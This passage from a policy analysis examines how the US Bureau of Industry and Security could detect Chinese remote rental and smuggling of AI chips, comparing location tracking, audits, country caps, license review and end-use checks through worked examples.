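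Companies may fight hardest over whether past rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS treated some of those rentals as violations, companies that had followed their lawyers' advice in 2025 could face penalties. They could cite the May guidance in their defense. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that under this guidance "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using their chips until further notice. The guidance didn't define "bona fide operators."

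Critics also object to how the government made the rule. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act to put the rule into force before asking for comments. The public has until January 19, 2027 to respond. The Act also exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of its regulations, so the rule may not face a real legal test until BIS penalizes someone.

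BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that other agencies drafted, though the unusual authorship doesn't make the rule invalid.

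The Malaysian government has cooperated so far. On November 18 it said that data centers must comply with the American rules. Six days later it advised them not to host or serve the seven companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). It has an incentive to help, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule. However, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) cites analysts who expect closer scrutiny to slow an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021.

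### What could reveal a rental?

The simplest way to find a Chinese tenant is to ask who the customer is and who owns it. For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies collect the full ownership structure, including each shareholder's percentage, and the names of directors and top executives. The companies would then use screening software to find links to restricted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 already requires licensed buyers to use know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

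These checks would easily have identified INF Tech and ByteDance, which seem to have dealt in their own names. But renting was legal then, so the companies had no reason to hide. A company that wants to evade the new rule can rent through a Singapore firm with local directors, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that screening software with incomplete data may miss a complicated ownership structure. The checks also take place before the contract starts, so they won't detect a genuine Singaporean customer that begins reselling its computing time three months later.

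Asking for ownership data can be illegal. Parker Poe (2026), writing about another BIS ownership rule, warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the information BIS wants. A Malaysian data center could then have to choose between breaking an American rule and breaking a Chinese or European one. A small shareholder in a customer with no connection to China might also not want a foreign cloud company to keep a copy of his passport.

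A weaker check compares the customer's business with the amount of computing it rents. A small biology laboratory renting thousands of chips would look odd. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because a smuggler can set up or buy a front company whose business explains the demand, such as an AI startup in Singapore.

Billing and capacity audits look at what happens after the contract starts. An auditor would review the provider's invoices, usage data and the logs that show which chips it assigned to whom. Total computing work is the product of four quantities:

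computing work = peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × time × number of chips

The new rule limits capacity, so an auditor would also need to know the largest number of chips assigned to Chinese customers at any one time. A customer that rents 1,000 B200s for one month gets about as much computing as one that rents 83 for a year, but only the first exceeds the limit.

Audits can also find undeclared work. Indosat's 2,304 chips can supply about 1.66 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the invoices added up to 1 million chip-hours and the electricity meter showed that nearly all the chips had been busy all month, somebody would have used about 660,000 chip-hours without an invoice. Tracking would make this calculation more reliable because the registry and location checks would show how many chips were in the building, so the operator couldn't hide a few racks to make the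 totals match.

Even perfect logs only show which account used the chips, and a front company can open an account. A customer can also divide its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. That would make it harder to split work undetected, but competitors would learn about each other's customers, including honest ones.

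Even without sharing, the audits reduce customers' privacy considerably. They don't have to reveal a customer's data or models, but a record of 2,000 chips running without a break for three weeks is a good sign that a company is training a large model. A rival would pay for that information. Avellar and Grunewald call the method "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting it to customers above a set size in high-risk countries. Auditors would then miss small customers that were secretly working together.

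Cloud providers could instead report to the government themselves. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers list each customer's total computing use twice a year, with billing records as evidence. This would cost BIS much less than sending auditors, but the information could arrive too late. With 2,304 B200s, a customer could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training in about three weeks and download the finished model months before the next report is due.

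Providers also have a stronger reason to stay quiet than Nvidia does. Nvidia has many other customers, whereas Tom's Hardware thinks it highly likely that Aolani existed mainly to lease hardware to ByteDance, so a report that ended the lease could put Aolani out of business. BIS could give large providers more reason to report honestly by requiring their reports to match an outside audit before it licensed any more chips, because a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon lose its customers anyway.

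### How much Chinese demand does renting meet?

No one has published a reliable total for remote chip use from China. BIS did not quantify remote use when it announced its rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so there is no official baseline for judging whether the rule works.

The three Blackwell deals in the table above come to about 45,000 chips. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, they equal about 113,000 H100s, or 17 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. But only INF Tech's 2,304 chips are reported to be in place, which would be less than 1 percent. These are also only the deals that reporters found, and a company can rent a few hundred chips from an ordinary cloud provider without attracting attention. Renting could easily supply more computing power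 than smuggling, or much less.

Part of this computing power would probably have been outside China anyway. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad, and it makes sense to use chips in Malaysia to run a chatbot for Southeast Asian users. This use doesn't replace smuggled chips in Shenzhen, although the profits and experience still help a Chinese AI developer.

### Would tracking push more companies to rent?

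Tracking would probably push some Chinese buyers to rent chips abroad instead, but perhaps not many, because renting was already much cheaper by mid-2026. An eight-chip B300 server then cost $1.1 million on the Chinese black market. Over four years of constant use, that is about $3.90 per chip-hour before electricity, compared with $1.40 at the American price of $400,000. A cloud company could therefore add up to $2.50 per chip-hour for its own costs and profit without exceeding the black-market figure. The price increase from tracking in the earlier example would widen that gap by only about 33 cents.

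Companies that kept buying smuggled chips at those prices must have had other reasons. A military institute can't send its data to a commercial data center in Johor, and a company on the Entity List may have trouble finding a data center that will rent to it. Others may want hardware that no foreign government can switch off. The Decoder cites a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek used thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips to train its models, while other Chinese companies were renting the same chips legally.

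Suppose tracking prevented the smuggling of 42,000 chips a year, as in the earlier estimate, and the buyers of half of those chips rented the same number abroad instead. A single cluster of the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia could hold all 21,000. China would still get half of the computing power that tracking seemed to block, but a count of smuggled chips would not include it.

For the US government, a rented chip is still better than a smuggled one, because BIS can threaten to cut off the cloud company's chip supply, and the company can close the customer's account the same day. Closing the account can't recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded, but it can stop the customer from training another one on those chips.

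The new rule may also increase smuggling, since companies that can no longer rent chips could turn to smugglers. Cloud companies that lose their Chinese tenants by February 2027 will need new ones, and some may be tempted to sell the chips instead. Location checks would help detect these sales, because chips that had been replying from Johor would stop.

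## How does tracking compare with country caps, license conditions and end-use checks?

Tracking gives officials most of its information after a sale. The US government can also act earlier by capping how many chips a country may buy, requiring a license for each sale, setting conditions for the data center that receives the chips, and sending officers to visit the buyer.

### Country caps

The only US attempt at country caps on AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. According to the law firm ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Bureau wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying companies and countries that accepted certain security measures. The rule set no cap for 18 close allies, blocked almost all sales to countries under a US arms embargo, and gave a quota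 to each of the more than 100 countries in between, including Malaysia and Singapore.

The Bureau set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Each country in the middle group, which included Singapore and Brazil, could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders didn't count toward the quota, and any buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Companies with approved data centers had separate limits, which would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027.

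A cap can prevent diversion even if nobody detects a lie. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the rest were H100s or H200s, all 80,000 came to about 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.6 times the quota for its whole country. Under the cap, its orders would have had to stop long before reaching that total, unless Company-1 had persuaded the Bureau to approve its data centers.

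The exemption for small orders would have helped smugglers who use shell companies. A hundred shell companies could have bought 170,000 H100s in a year without using any of a country's quota. Smugglers could also have competed for the quota itself. Someone who can resell a server in China at a 175 percent markup can outbid a local cloud company, so a cap could shut out honest buyers more than smugglers.

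Nobody knows how well the caps would have worked, because the Bureau never enforced them. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and from US partners and allies. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule only days later. The Bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### The license requirement for five countries

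The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in the same November rule. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries. When an independent Malaysian company orders chips, BIS can now ask who owns the company, where the chips will run and who will pay for them, and it can refuse the sale before the chips ship.

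The exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or parent lets large American cloud companies receive chips at their data centers in Johor without a license application for each delivery, though the exporter must still report each sale. But a US headquarters is weak evidence that a buyer is honest, since Janford, ALX and Hao Global were all American companies. If Hao Global had opened a branch in Malaysia, its orders might have qualified for the exclusion, though the exporter's reports would have given BIS a record of them.

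The choice of the five countries is also somewhat uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the Bureau published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Singapore and Malaysia appear in many of the known schemes, but smugglers had already turned to European countries not on the list.

### Did license review catch a company with an empty office?

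BIS has licensed H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026, which already provides some evidence of how well it vets buyers. Exporters must also certify that the United States has enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The customer checks are the only conditions in the rule that would help expose a front company.

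*The New York Times* investigated New Matrix, one of the approved companies. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of the report, describes the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. The building was an empty shell with wires hanging in place of lights, and its directory didn't list New Matrix. Yet the Commerce Department had vetted the company for security risks and allowed it to build H200s into AI computers.

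The owners were a second warning sign. Corporate records connect them to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies related to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The *Times* had raised similar doubts in September about another approved company, Maginfra.

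An empty office doesn't prove diversion, since New Matrix might work from another site. Two doubtful companies are also too few to estimate what share of approvals were mistakes. But the reporters found both warning signs by visiting the address and searching corporate records, which reviewers could have done before approving the company. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the necessary due diligence (Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

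The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If he did, more staff or better data might not have changed the outcome of the reviews.

BIS has also suspended a rule that might have helped. The rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule would cover New Matrix only if listed parties owned at least half of it, and the reported link to Wise Road may be weaker than that.

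Tracking would have been a poor substitute for the missing visit. A ping from a server in Beijing could confirm that New Matrix's chips were somewhere in the area, but not whether they were in the vacant building or a military laboratory across town. New Matrix also planned to assemble servers, presumably for other companies to use, so a registry would have needed to record who received each one.

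### Conditions for approved data centers

The data center validated end user program, which BIS created in the fall of 2024, lets approved companies receive controlled chips without a new license for each shipment. A company applies once and describes its customers and its security. In return for approval, it must keep inventory logs, file regular reports and allow US officials to visit.

The Diffusion Rule would have added more security requirements, three of which were due to start in January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It would also have let some trusted American and allied companies put up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country in the middle group. BIS would have had to rely mostly on the companies' own figures to enforce that limit. Location checks could have provided an independent count of a company's chips in each region.

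Inventory logs have the same weakness, because the owner writes them, but they make a long deception harder. A company that secretly sells 4,000 chips has to keep listing them in every later log, and each false report gives prosecutors more evidence that the company knew what it was doing. If the logs include serial numbers, BIS can also pick a few dozen chips at random and demand a signed reply from each.

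### How does an end-use check work?

BIS can do an end-use check before it decides on a license or after the goods arrive. Analysts choose most cases from license applications and export filings, looking for unfamiliar buyers, sensitive goods, or purchases that don't fit the buyer's business. They send each case to an export control officer posted in the region or to other staff at a US embassy. The official arranges a visit, in some countries through the host government, and asks what the company does. If the goods have arrived, the official also asks to see them and compares the serial numbers with the shipping papers.

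If the visit goes badly, BIS can refuse the license, open an investigation or restrict the company. If it can't confirm that a company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Companies on the list can't use license exceptions, and they have to sign a statement about the end use even to buy goods that need no license.

The Unverified List has helped BIS get access for end-use checks. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would start moving a company onto the list if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, and onto the Entity List after 60 more days. China then allowed more visits. BIS took 25 Chinese organizations off the Unverified List in December 2022 and 27 more in August 2023, after confirming that they were genuine. It moved nine Russian organizations to the Entity List because Russia was still blocking the checks.

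These results show that visits can establish whether a company is real. They provide little evidence about whether AI chips stay where they are supposed to be, and BIS doesn't appear to have published separate results for AI chips. In December 2025, the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged a warehouse full of dummy machines for what is now the best-documented check on AI servers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest ways to make staging harder. Before the visit, the company would submit its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks, and logs showing when the chips arrived. Inspectors would then test whether the machines work.

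### One order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian company founded six months ago orders 10,000 B200s. The chips come in 1,250 servers, cost about $375 million at $300,000 a server, and need about 12.5 megawatts of power. The company says it will run them all in a data center in Johor, but it plans to send 4,000 to China three months after installing them.

**A cap** would require BIS to check the order against Malaysia's quota. The chips total 360 million TPP, or 46 percent of the quota in the Diffusion Rule. If other buyers had already used 70 percent of the quota, BIS would have to refuse about a third of the order, whether or not the company was honest. If enough of the quota remained, BIS could approve the order without learning anything about the company.

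**License review** offers the best chance of stopping the order before any chips ship. A reviewer can ask for the lease, the power contract, the names of customers and the source of the $375 million. A company that can't show where it will get 12.5 megawatts has no way to run the chips. But this company does have a data center, so its papers may all be genuine. The review also delays honest buyers. If each chip could earn $2 an hour, a 60-day wait would postpone $28.8 million in revenue.

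The result of **an end-use check** would depend on its date. In the first three months, an officer would find every chip in place. After that, 40 percent would be missing, and checking six randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. A visit by BIS on a random day in the first year would have a 75 percent chance of coming after the chips had left. If BIS always checked within 90 days of delivery, it would never catch this company.

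Before the sale, **tracking** would reveal only that the company had never owned AI chips. Once the chips were running, the trusted servers would get 10,000 replies from Johor. Three months later, 4,000 chips would stop replying at about the same time, and BIS could ask about them within days. Officers would then have some chance of finding the crates before they left Malaysia. At the highest cost estimate given earlier, the checks would cost about $125,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips.

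| Tool | Learned before the sale | Learned at delivery | Learned a year later | Cost to the buyer | Deception that would still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | How much of the quota is left | Nothing more | Nothing; the missing chips still count as Malaysian | Possibly part or all of the order | Diverting chips within the quota, or splitting the order |
| License review | Owners, funding, site and customers | Whether the shipping papers match the license | Nothing, unless the license requires reports | Weeks or months of delay | Forged papers, a hidden owner, or a later change of plan |
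| Data center conditions | Security plans and expected customers | The first inventory | Two more reports | Staff time, security work and some customers' privacy | False logs |
| End-use check | Whether the company and building exist | Whether the chips arrived | Whether they are still there, if an officer returns | A few days of staff time | Dummy servers, or moving the chips after the visit |
| Tracking | The company's history with chips, if any | Which chips are running near Johor | Which chips have moved or gone silent | Little money, but a network connection for the checks | A hidden owner or remote use from China |

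Tracking is the best of these tools against this plan, because the chips ran in Johor before they left. Against some other plans, another tool would work better. If a Chinese company secretly owned the buyer and kept every chip in Johor, only the ownership questions in license review or the data center application would have much chance of exposing it. If the company shipped everything to China on arrival, the chips would never respond from Johor. BIS would then have to work out why, and a visit might do that faster.

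### Would tracking justify looser limits?

Supporters argue that tracking would let BIS approve sales it now has to refuse. Others worry that if chips passed their location checks, officials would stop asking about owners and customers.

We can test both arguments with a simple example. Suppose 100 new companies apply for chips. Ninety are honest, five plan to move their chips to China, and five have secret Chinese owners and will keep the chips in place. Suppose tracking exposes four of the five that move chips, and a careful ownership review exposes three of the five with secret owners.

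| Checks used | Dishonest companies left | Share of remaining companies that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Ownership review only | 7 of 97 | 7% |
| Tracking only | 6 of 96 | 6% |
| Both | 3 of 93 | 3% |

If BIS adds tracking to its ownership review, the share of dishonest companies falls from 7 to 3 percent, which could justify a higher quota or faster approvals. If BIS instead relaxes the review because the tracking replies look good, the share falls only to 6 percent, and approving twice as many companies on that basis would send more chips to dishonest companies than before. Tracking could therefore justify looser limits only if BIS keeps checking who owns the buyer.

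BIS could also raise a buyer's limit gradually. It might allow the Malaysian company 1,000 chips at first and release the next batch once those chips had replied from Johor for 60 days. A shell company that sent its first batch straight to China would then get 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. The protection would be much weaker against a smuggler with a real data center, who could pass every stage, earn money by renting out the chips, and ship all 10,000 to China after the last delivery.

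BIS already gives trusted buyers a looser limit by exempting American companies, and it did so without requiring tracking. Adding location checks for these companies would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the trust is justified, since large cloud companies already keep detailed inventories.

### Tracking as a license condition

BIS can attach conditions to an export license, and breaking them violates the export rules. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using this power to require exporters to carry out verification. BIS would not have to wait for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, and since November 2026 it has been able to apply such conditions to most large sales to independent companies in Malaysia.

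For the 10,000 chips, a license could require the following:

- The exporter gives BIS the identity of every chip before shipment.
- Each chip replies from Johor within 60 days of delivery, and weekly after that.
- The buyer announces repairs and planned shutdowns in advance, and asks BIS before it moves or resells a chip.
- BIS receives any mismatch at the same time as the exporter.
- The exporter stops further deliveries if more than 2 percent of the chips are silent without explanation.

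The main advantage of such a license condition is that BIS would not have to prove where chips went after they stopped replying. If 4,000 chips stopped replying and the company couldn't present them, it would have broken the license, and BIS could suspend the rest of the order. Without the condition, BIS might need months to gather evidence that the chips were in China. The exporter would usually hold the license, so it would have to pass the conditions on to the Malaysian buyer. BIS can require the buyer to acknowledge them in writing.

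The wording of the fourth condition matters because existing tools don't necessarily send data to the government. Mills (2026) writes in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, citing Bloomberg, that enrolling in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't automatically oblige a company to share location data with Nvidia or US authorities. A license that required only "location monitoring" could leave all the evidence with the buyer.

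License conditions apply only to sales that need a license. They would not cover chips bought inside the United States, as in the Tampa and Houston cases, or most sales in Western Europe. They also would not cover sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries, unless BIS added location checks to the reporting that the exclusion already requires.

Host governments may object too. In December 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country would accept US conditions on where American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia, but he ruled out similar limits on Chinese and other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about manufacturing, so it isn't clear whether he would accept American location checks in Malaysian data centers. BIS could refuse to license chips for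 a company that rejected the checks, but it would need Malaysia's help to inspect the building if the chips stopped responding.
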